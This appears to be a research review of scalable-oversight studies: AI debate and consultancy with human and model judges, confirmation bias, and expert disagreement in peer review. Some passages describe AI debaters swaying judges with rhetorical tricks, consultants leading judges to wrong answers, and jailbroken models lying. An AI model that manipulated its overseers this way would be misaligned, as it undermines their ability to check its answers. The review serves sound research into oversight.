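An assistant with a good but imperfect record poses a harder problem, because the judge has a reason to trust it before checking anything. In the longer version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on this, using two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know.

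In the smaller-scale task, 192 online participants answered four questions each, before and after chatting with a model that was right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others. The difference in overall improvement was not significant, but in an exploratory analysis, those who had read the arguments did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong.

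Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer after the model first gave a wrong one. In 20 of them, the model simply changed its answer. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. This is real checking, but it depends on the model contradicting itself, and a more consistent model could be just as wrong.

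The main experiment gave people much more time, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 with its reasoning. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Again, 75% of the answers were correct. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

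The list did not help, as people who had it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Domain experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert to something useful, so better suggestions might have helped. A separate group of ten people worked without any AI and also scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI. Ten people are too few to show that the AI made anyone do worse, but there is no sign here that it helped.

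After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. GPT-4's answers contained many separate claims, and people may have grown more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed one of these claims. For example, one answer about Lojban depended on whether *klaku* means "cry". Someone could look the word up and correctly confirm this, but the grammar of the sentence could still be wrong.

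Recchia and colleagues stress that little can be concluded from their findings about more elaborate kinds of help, such as debates over several rounds. Still, unrestricted web access and a financial reward did not protect their participants from confirmation bias.

People may also stop admitting that they don't know. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with 3,132 participants and questions chosen so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when the advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy made people more careful, though they still withheld judgment far less often than people without AI. For someone judging the importance of a paper outside their field, "I don't know" will often be the best answer.

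### Debates with human judges

Recent experiments on debate with human judges have had mixed results. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Each person gave an answer, took part in three rounds with either two opposed AI debaters or a single consultant, and then answered again.

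Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference between the two was largest among people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debates. Across both groups, when the consultant argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge gave in about half the time. An opponent seems to help mainly by answering bad arguments.

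Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger effect. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, and chose the false statements to fit a common misconception. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research rather than restricting an existing market. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated which statement was true.

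Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy again did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of the gain from debate may come from judges who dropped a misconception and then guessed, but guessing would be right only half the time, and 57.6% is above that level. Pooling verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate among themselves added no further improvement.

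In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues studied how easily a debater can sway the judge by style. They generated debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The 369 participants read one debate each and had to rely on the debaters for the facts of the case. In most debates, Liu and colleagues had rewritten one side to use a rhetorical trick: repeating an early framing of the case, adding length, using legal-sounding jargon or committing logical fallacies.

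These tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped accusers whether the suspect was innocent or guilty. No single trick had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6 points apply to selected tricks, not to any trick a debater might try.

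Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was the same in every version of a given story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier. The two figures average about half, which is what random guessing would give.

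The results of these two studies are compatible, because a debate can teach people facts that correct a misconception and still leave them open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues compared people before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared ordinary debates with manipulated ones and had no group that judged without a debate. The kind of task probably matters too. In Carro and colleagues' study, a debater could settle the question by supplying a fact that the judge lacked. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, both sides had to stick to the facts of the story, and the judge had to weigh motive, opportunity and physical evidence. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that it would be worth testing whether directing judges to the most telling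 evidence helps.

### Judges that verify and judges that summarise

Elasky and colleagues used AI models as both debaters and judges, which let them examine how the judges used the arguments. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. They compared this with a setup in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

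They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores poorly even if most answers are right. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge verified, without critic | Judge verified, with critic |
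|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking the answer after hearing the critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows something useful and the judge treats what it hears as a claim to verify. Their evidence cannot show which condition matters more, because each pairing met either both conditions or neither. The gain for the first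 pairing fell to 7.3 points when they used a simpler prompt.

The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's score, which they could also have reached by copying it. Elasky and colleagues had to read the verdicts to see that these judges had done the work themselves. Studies of human judges that report only accuracy, or only agreement with experts, would not show this difference.

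Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. Most of the gain was in recognizing wrong answers, because the critic could point to an input on which a program failed or a grid that broke the proposed rule. One good objection that the judge can test therefore seems to help about as much as a full debate.

Debate also had mixed effects on the model judges in Carro and colleagues' study. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of three other commercial models hardly changed. Carro and colleagues think these models already had most of the facts, so debate gave them little new information.

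*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the two advisers change their minds. The advisers look for the point on which their disagreement depends and try to settle it, instead of defending fixed positions. On expert-level exam questions, AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But in the paper's mathematical analysis, the judge almost always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree, so the result depends mainly on how good the advisers are. The judge is deferring to the advisers, which is safe only if they are honest, and Jiang and colleagues assume that they are.

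### Why the results differ

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could search the whole web, but a list of questions to research did not help them. The fact-checkers and law students did benefit, and their assistants had already found the relevant passage. Being able to look things up therefore doesn't by itself explain which judges benefited. The results fit the idea that an assistant helps by doing the long search and leaving the judge something small to check.

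How often the assistant is right also matters. Rahman and colleagues' figures for consultancy allow a rough calculation with the previous section's model of an assisted judge. Their consultant was right in 218 of 448 sessions, or 49%. Judges gave the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right (so *f* is 0.16) and in 37% of those where it was wrong (so *d* is 0.37). They scored 60% overall, 11 points more than if they had copied the consultant.

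Now suppose that the same judges had an adviser that was right 75% of the time. They would score

$$0.75 \times 0.84 + 0.25 \times 0.37 \approx 0.72$$

and would do better to copy it. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who had just such an adviser, scored 71%. The close match is partly luck, since the people and the questions were different, and people who expect good advice probably overturn less of it. But it shows that a judge with a fixed ability to spot bad advice can look discerning in one experiment and worse than useless in another.

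The choice of baseline can also decide whether a result counts as a success:

| Experiment and help | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, quotations | Other people without help | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | The same people before the debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | The same people before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
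| Recchia and colleagues, chat | The same people before the chat | 55% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | The model alone | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, research questions | People who saw only the model's answer | 74% | 73% |

The two rows on chat describe the same participants, who scored 16 points higher than their own first guesses but four points lower than the model. Carro and colleagues' debate looks much less impressive when its participants are compared with models. They reached 57.6% after hearing two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue, but the five commercial models that served as judges scored between 85% and 93% on such statements before any debate. The participants could have done far better by accepting the answers of one of those models.

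Whether that criticism is fair depends on the purpose. If an editor only wants the right verdict and has good reason to trust the assistant, judges should do better than they would by copying its answers. If the aim is to find out whether the assistant deserves trust, copying it is useless, and the most important measure is how accurate judges are when the assistant is wrong. By that measure, the quotations did no harm and the opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment helped, though neither result is obvious from overall accuracy.

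### What the answer keys covered

All of these experiments scored judges against a known answer: a fact-checker's label, a legal requirement, the findings of journal articles, the solution of a detective story or a test that a program had to pass. They measured how well judges assessed correctness, not significance, novelty or direction.

Some of the tasks sound more like matters of opinion or professional judgment than they were. Experts had settled Rahman and colleagues' claims about Covid-19 from the literature, although the claims were controversial among the public. For the legal review, Worledge and colleagues had worked with judges and court lawyers to break the task into small yes-or-no questions, and their annotators marked only 11 of 8,400 answers as unclear. The detective stories are perhaps closest in form to a judgment of importance, because the judge has to weigh several kinds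 of evidence and no single fact decides the case. Each story still has a right answer, the culprit, and the judges did about as well as chance on these stories.

Carro and colleagues cite a related study of their own from 2025 that did use subjective questions. It found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, and that judges tended to favour whichever side spoke second. Because the questions had no right answers, the study could measure persuasion but not whether a debate improved anyone's judgment.

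Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic could eventually help with open-ended work by turning a vague overall judgment into specific objections. They suggest that it might expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. Finding these would be valuable, but both are errors of correctness. If the critic found no such errors, the judge would have no better idea of whether the proposal was worth funding.

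## How far experts agree with one another

Scoring an assisted judge against experts works only to the extent that experts agree with one another. If a second expert would often have given a different verdict from the first, a judge can disagree with the first without having judged badly.

### The same criticisms, rated twice

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between correctness and significance, because their scientists rated the same criticisms on both. For 27 of the 82 papers, a second scientist with matching expertise also rated all the criticisms. The two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on correctness and 59.9% of the time on significance. They rated significance on three levels: an insightful concern that would meaningfully improve the paper, a marginal one such as a typo, or a point that the reviewer should have left out.

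Part of this gap comes from the third level of significance and from how few criticisms the scientists rejected as incorrect. Both scientists rated the significance of 743 of the 908 criticisms, so they had both accepted those as correct. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist thought were wrong, both rejected only 36, and they disagreed about the other 129. This explains the low kappa for correctness. An experimenter who wanted to test whether assisted judges can spot bad criticisms would have a much less reliable answer key than the 85.8% agreement suggests.

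However, the design may also understate disagreement about significance. The comparison of significance left out criticisms whose correctness was in dispute, and the scientists would presumably have disagreed about the significance of many of those too. The data show that experts often disagree about significance, but they are weaker evidence that experts disagree about it more than about correctness.

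The scientists also rated criticisms rather than whole papers. A missing control experiment can be a significant flaw in an unimportant paper, so these ratings don't measure whether two scientists would agree on which of the 82 papers mattered most.

The journals' own reviewers differed a lot in what they criticised. Kim and colleagues used a language model, calibrated on 164 hand-labelled pairs, to find criticisms that made the same point about the same part of a paper. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms matched another's in this way, though 43.8% were at least about a part of the paper that the other reviewer also criticised. Two reviewers who reach different verdicts may therefore be reacting to different problems, and an assistant could help just by showing each of them the other's list.

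### Safety researchers comparing proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test judgments about direction more directly in *TASTE*, a benchmark for how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had no other ground truth, so they first had to find cases in which human researchers agree.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for four-month projects, three for each of 45 motivating questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and four of them read each proposal. The researchers gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical AI-written idea, to 5, for the level of a full-time safety researcher. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

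People who have just talked to each other tend to agree, even if neither has learned anything, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who served as held-out experts. The table shows their agreement on pairs of proposals written for the same question, excluding ties, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
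|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the researchers' first judgments were barely distinguishable from chance. Discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion, which was true of about a fifth of all judgments.

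Even that result rests on little data. With 58 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points either way, and the true margin is wider because the same people and proposals recur. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 and agreed with the others 62% of the time, compared with 59% across all of that researcher's first judgments. The other six who reported strong confidence after discussion also agreed more with held-out colleagues than they had at first, but none contributed more than eight comparisons.

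Oddly, strong confidence meant little before the discussions and more afterwards. Perhaps talking to a colleague mainly taught the researchers which of their preferences they could defend, and did less to improve the preferences themselves. Averaging the confident researchers' first scores with their partners' scores gave only 57%, so the discussion may have added something that pooling did not. If so, an assistant might be useful mainly for telling a judge when to withhold judgement.

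To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They also allowed comparisons between proposals written for different questions. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree on 77% of them. For most pairs, the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that a single held-out researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%.

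Experts can agree about research proposals when one of them is confident and sees a big difference. But a funder rarely needs help with those cases. Keeping only those cases also removes proposals that divide experts, which may well include unusual ideas.

The very low agreement at the start may not be typical of research in general. An AI system had already selected and polished the proposals, and nearly three quarters of the scores were 2 or 3. Agreeing on a ranking is harder when the candidates are all about equally good. The researchers also sometimes rated proposals outside their specialities.

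### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The model also devised the categories, so the shares are only a rough guide. The last column is an interpretation.

| Main cause | Share | Could better information remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
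| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Yes |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Yes, with clearer instructions |
| One did not know about earlier work | 9% | Yes |
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Sometimes |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Probably not |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

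The first four causes account for 37% of the disagreements, and an assistant that explained the text and searched the literature could plausibly deal with them. If all of these disagreements became agreements, initial agreement would rise from 53% to about 70%. That is surely too optimistic, because the discussions gave researchers a chance to correct these mistakes and overall agreement with the other pair was still only 49% afterwards. When agreement is close to chance, a researcher who corrects a misreading is about as likely to move away from a held-out colleague's view as towards it.

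Different expectations about facts are an intermediate case. If two researchers disagree about whether a detector trained on one model will work on another, an experiment could settle the question, but nobody has run it yet when they are judging the proposal. An assistant could still show them how similar detectors have performed, which might bring their expectations closer together.

One recorded disagreement had more than one cause. Two researchers were comparing proposals about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first preferred a simple project to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces. It seemed the natural place to start, and this researcher knew of no papers on the topic. The second thought the project unoriginal and preferred another proposal, citing research which found that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After they discussed it, the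 first researcher scored the two proposals equally but still ranked the simple project slightly ahead, while the second still preferred the other. They now had the same information but disagreed about how much a lack of novelty should count against a sensible first step.

### How much uplift such labels can reveal

Disagreement among experts limits how much improvement an experiment can detect. Suppose that experts have a shared view of which of two proposals is better, but that each expert independently reports it with probability *q* and the opposite with probability 1 − *q*. Two experts agree if they both report the shared view or both miss it, so the probability *p* that they agree is

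$$p = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

and, assuming that experts do better than chance,

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

For the researchers' first judgments, *p* = 0.53 gives *q* ≈ 0.62, so a judge who always knew the shared view would match a given expert only 62% of the time. A judge as good as the experts would match a given expert 53% of the time, three percentage points better than guessing. An experimenter would need about 2,200 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

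Under the same model, a judge who knows the shared view with probability *r* matches an expert's label with probability *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*). If assistance raises *r*, the measured score rises by only (2*q* − 1) times that increase.

| Agreement between two experts | Best possible score against one expert | Measured gain when the judge really improves by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 5 points |
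| 68% | 80% | 12 points |
| 77% | 87% | 15 points |

So an experiment could find almost no uplift even if the assistance worked well. Combining labels from several experts would help if their errors are independent. With *q* = 0.62, the majority of three experts would report the shared view 68% of the time, and the majority of nine would report it 77% of the time.

These figures depend on strong assumptions, the most doubtful being that both experts are equally accurate. The 68% figure compares a strongly confident researcher with held-out researchers who could have any level of confidence. If the held-out researchers were less reliable, the confident researcher's labels were more than 80% accurate. How much more can't be determined from agreement alone, because 68% agreement would also occur if the labels were perfect and the held-out researchers were right 68% of the time, or the other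 way round.

The model also treats all pairs of proposals as equally hard. If some are easy and the rest are toss-ups, the best possible score is lower than the table shows. In the extreme case, experts always agree on 6% of pairs and toss a coin for the others. They would still agree 53% of the time, but even a perfect judge would match an expert only 53% of the time. Experts may also share mistakes, for example if they trained in the same place and all overrate the same fashionable method. The labels then look reliable, and a judge scores higher by making the same mistakes. A judge who learns one expert's personal tastes could even score above the maximum in the table without understanding the proposals any better.

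Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that the scores of two grant reviewers often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that this caps how well any outside method can be expected to agree with reviewers. The cap is higher than the correlation itself, because someone who knew the reviewers' shared view perfectly would agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with one another.

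### Committees and referees

Conferences have tested agreement on a larger scale, but only for the overall decision. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random that year would have disagreed on 35.1%, so Cohen's kappa was about 0.34. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

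The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement, because it treats the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

The committees disagreed most about which papers to highlight with a talk. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three, hardly better than chance. Chairs who pick these papers consider their interest to a broad audience as well as the scores, so this is probably the closest the experiment came to testing agreement about importance. The test was small, though, and any noisy process will be unreliable at picking out the top few per cent, whatever is being judged.

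Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs responsible for disputed papers what the other committee had written. They got responses about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. The chairs' comments described some real disagreements about how valuable a contribution was, as well as cases in which only one committee had noticed close earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flawed method. The kind of AI assistance that worked in experiments with answer keys could help committees catch such problems, but it would not obviously help with the disagreements about value.

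Better information would not necessarily bring full agreement either. In a related survey, researchers who had submitted several NeurIPS papers together ranked those papers by scientific contribution. In about a third of comparisons between two papers, they disagreed on which was better. They presumably understood the papers and knew the relevant literature. Some may have favoured the paper they had worked on more, but the result suggests that even people who know the work very well can disagree about its value.

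Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

where *f* is the part common to all reviewers of the paper, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, half of the remaining variation therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence find this unsurprising, since reviewers judge subjective criteria such as novelty as well as more objective ones such as rigour. But each reviewer gave only one overall score, so the model cannot show whether the disagreement was about novelty or about rigour.

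In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used 134,912 public reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no reliable trend. This is probably too low, because the same method predicted 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the experiment had found 26.6%. Huang points out that reviewers see one another's opinions before settling on their final scores. Their scores converge, and the statistical model treats some of this convergence as evidence about the paper's quality.

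Journals show a similar pattern. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Agreement averaged only 0.17 by kappa and 0.34 by measures based on correlation. However, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, argues that kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is. By measures such as AC1, the journal's referees agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. But a high AC1 does not show how well referees can pick out the few papers an editor most wants.

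Old referee reports would be more useful here if experts had scored importance and method separately and had disagreed more about one than the other. Experts may not separate the two very well. Rons and Spruyt (2006), in *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results*, studied expert ratings of research teams at two Belgian universities. At the University of Antwerp, panels of three or four experts rated teams on academic quality, productivity, scientific relevance and future prospects. Agreement among the experts varied widely by field. In biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics and one area of medicine, their ratings were significantly correlated on every criterion. In informatics and two other areas of medicine, the correlations were not significant on any criterion.

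But the ratings for different criteria were strongly correlated (0.65 to 0.96), even where the experts disagreed about the teams. Good teams may be good at everything, or each expert may have formed one general impression and used it to fill in all four scores. In that case, agreement on "relevance" would mostly reflect agreement about the general impression. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about one criticism at a time and making significance conditional on correctness.

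### Noise or a real difference in values

These disagreements may be errors in judging a paper's true importance. They may also arise because experts reasonably want different things from research, in which case there may be no single correct level of importance to judge.

One way to test the two views is to have the same experts judge the same work again. If the disagreement is mostly noise, experts should disagree with their own earlier verdicts almost as much as with their colleagues' verdicts. If it comes from stable differences in values, each expert should be fairly consistent over time but still disagree with the others.

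In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts scored business proposals based on patents for qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% had gone up by one point and 25% had gone down by one. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few scores.

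Lin and colleagues nevertheless favour the second view, arguing that experts often disagree because they apply different but reasonable standards. They found that a language model could imitate some experts much more easily than others, and that telling it an expert's stated criteria often made the imitation worse. This suggests that experts cannot fully explain how they judge, but it does not show that their unexplained judgments are sound. The changes after three months fit the noise view at least as well as the second view.

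The model also matched the experts' scores far more often on technical validity (36%) than on innovativeness (4%). Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a reader can judge technical validity from the proposal itself, while innovativeness requires outside knowledge or value judgments. But the model did almost as well on market size (34%), which surely requires outside knowledge too. These figures also measure how often the model matched the experts, not how much the experts agreed with one another.

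Sandström and Thelwall also regard much of the disagreement as systematic. In their reading of earlier research, grant reviewers give different weights to originality, feasibility, track record and potential impact even when they follow the same guidelines. The disagreements over criteria in TASTE fit this account, but the misreadings and missed papers are plainly errors rather than differences in values. Both views therefore describe part of the evidence, and these studies don't show how large each part is.

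In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a principled reason to expect real differences in judgments of importance. He argued that significance always depends on people's interests, including practical needs and curiosity. He compared the sciences to maps, which can be accurate or inaccurate, but whether a map shows the features that matter depends on what its users want to do. Similarly, a theorem about scheduling is true or false for everyone, but a hospital manager and a complexity theorist may reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

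Some opinions about significance are still better than others. A hospital manager, for example, can be wrong about whether a faster algorithm would help the hospital. Kitcher's ideal was for people to set research priorities together after learning the relevant facts and hearing what others need, and an assistant could help with this in many ways. But the experimenter has to say whose interests count before scoring anyone's answer.

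TASTE gave its researchers a broad common purpose. Its instructions described the fellowship, including its length and budget, and specified that projects should help advanced AI turn out well. The researchers still agreed only 53% of the time at first, probably either because the purpose didn't specify how to trade importance against tractability or because they made mistakes in applying it.

How an experimenter should build the labels depends on which of the two views they take. If disagreement is noise, averaging more experts brings the labels closer to the truth. If it reflects different interests, averaging produces a compromise that may not represent anyone, and it would be better to score a judge separately against each group of experts. Cortes and Lawrence add that consistent decisions aren't necessarily correct, since two committees that accepted the papers with the most references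 would agree perfectly. They also see some value in inconsistent errors, because a good but unfashionable paper that one committee rejects might still get past another.

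## Later outcomes and agreed problems as substitutes for an answer key

If two committees disagree about a paper, one could wait several years and see whether other scientists used it or ignored it. Since the experts could not provide an answer key, this might serve as one.

### Citations

Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations of all 414 accepted papers. Because a few papers collect thousands of citations, they used the logarithm of the count. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

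They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Some of this contrast would arise anyway, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Suppose the conference had accepted the top quarter of papers by score, and scores predicted citations equally well throughout. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is lower, but only by about two standard errors, so this is at best suggestive evidence that reviewers have more trouble ranking strong papers.

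Reviewers also judged whether a paper could have a major impact or was unlikely to have much, a question closer to significance. Their answers correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the quality scores, though a yes-or-no question is cruder than a ten-point scale, which by itself lowers the correlation. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

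Other studies of machine learning conferences have found varying correlations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports about 0.15 for accepted papers at ICLR and about 0.1 at NeurIPS. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports much higher figures for ICLR, 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, but from only 126 papers. Reviewers probably have limited foresight.

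The best-known study of this kind in medicine is by Siler, Lee and Bero, who followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) summarises the results. The three journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest. The accepted papers were cited more on average, but the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

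Rejected papers outnumbered accepted ones by twelve to one, so if someone had drawn 14 of the 819 published papers at random, all 14 would have been rejected papers about one time in three. The result suggests that the editors could not pick out future highly cited papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them. Not every rejection was necessarily a mistake, either. Fiona Godlee, then editor-in-chief of the *BMJ*, pointed out that an excellent biotechnology study might fall outside a clinical journal's focus.

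*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* gives a more favourable picture of journals. Papers that one journal had rejected later received, on average, only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them. Because this comparison is within the same journal, the journal's prestige cannot explain the difference.

Authors may judge their own papers better than reviewers do. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023, another machine learning conference, to rank their own submissions. Over the next 16 months, the papers authors ranked first received twice as many citations as those they ranked last. Among accepted papers, the gap was 13.5 citations when Su and colleagues sorted each author's papers by the author's ranking, and 7.9 when they sorted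 them by final review score. Only the first gap was statistically significant.

However, this comparison depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it lower than their other submissions. If it entered the comparison once, it added about 3.5 citations to one of the averages, which cover 280 authors. Without it, the gaps would be about 10 citations for the authors' rankings and 11 for the review scores. The evidence from rejected papers is stronger. Among these, the authors' favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their least favourites 6.4, while the highest and lowest scorers hardly differed (10.0 and 9.2). Authors know their own work better than any reviewer does, but they can also promote their favourites, which might explain some of the extra citations.

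### What citations measure and what they miss

A citation shows that another researcher found a reason to mention the work. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations do not capture adoption in industry, use in public policy or effects on public awareness. If a hundred hospitals adopted the engineer's scheduling algorithm, its citation count might not change. Highly technical work also tends to collect fewer citations than its scientific value would suggest. The most-cited papers in science tend to describe widely used methods rather than breakthroughs.

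A paper's citations also depend on how many people write about its subject. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* warns that a popular field can raise a paper's citation count regardless of its quality. In Su and colleagues' data, citations to the ICML papers rose around the submission deadlines of later conferences, and rose most for the conferences with the most submissions. A mediocre paper on language models can therefore easily collect more citations than an excellent one on operating theatres.

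Visibility is harder to correct for, because the reviewers' verdict affects it. A paper that a famous journal accepts gets more readers, and some of them will cite it. Reviewers can then seem to have predicted a success they partly caused.

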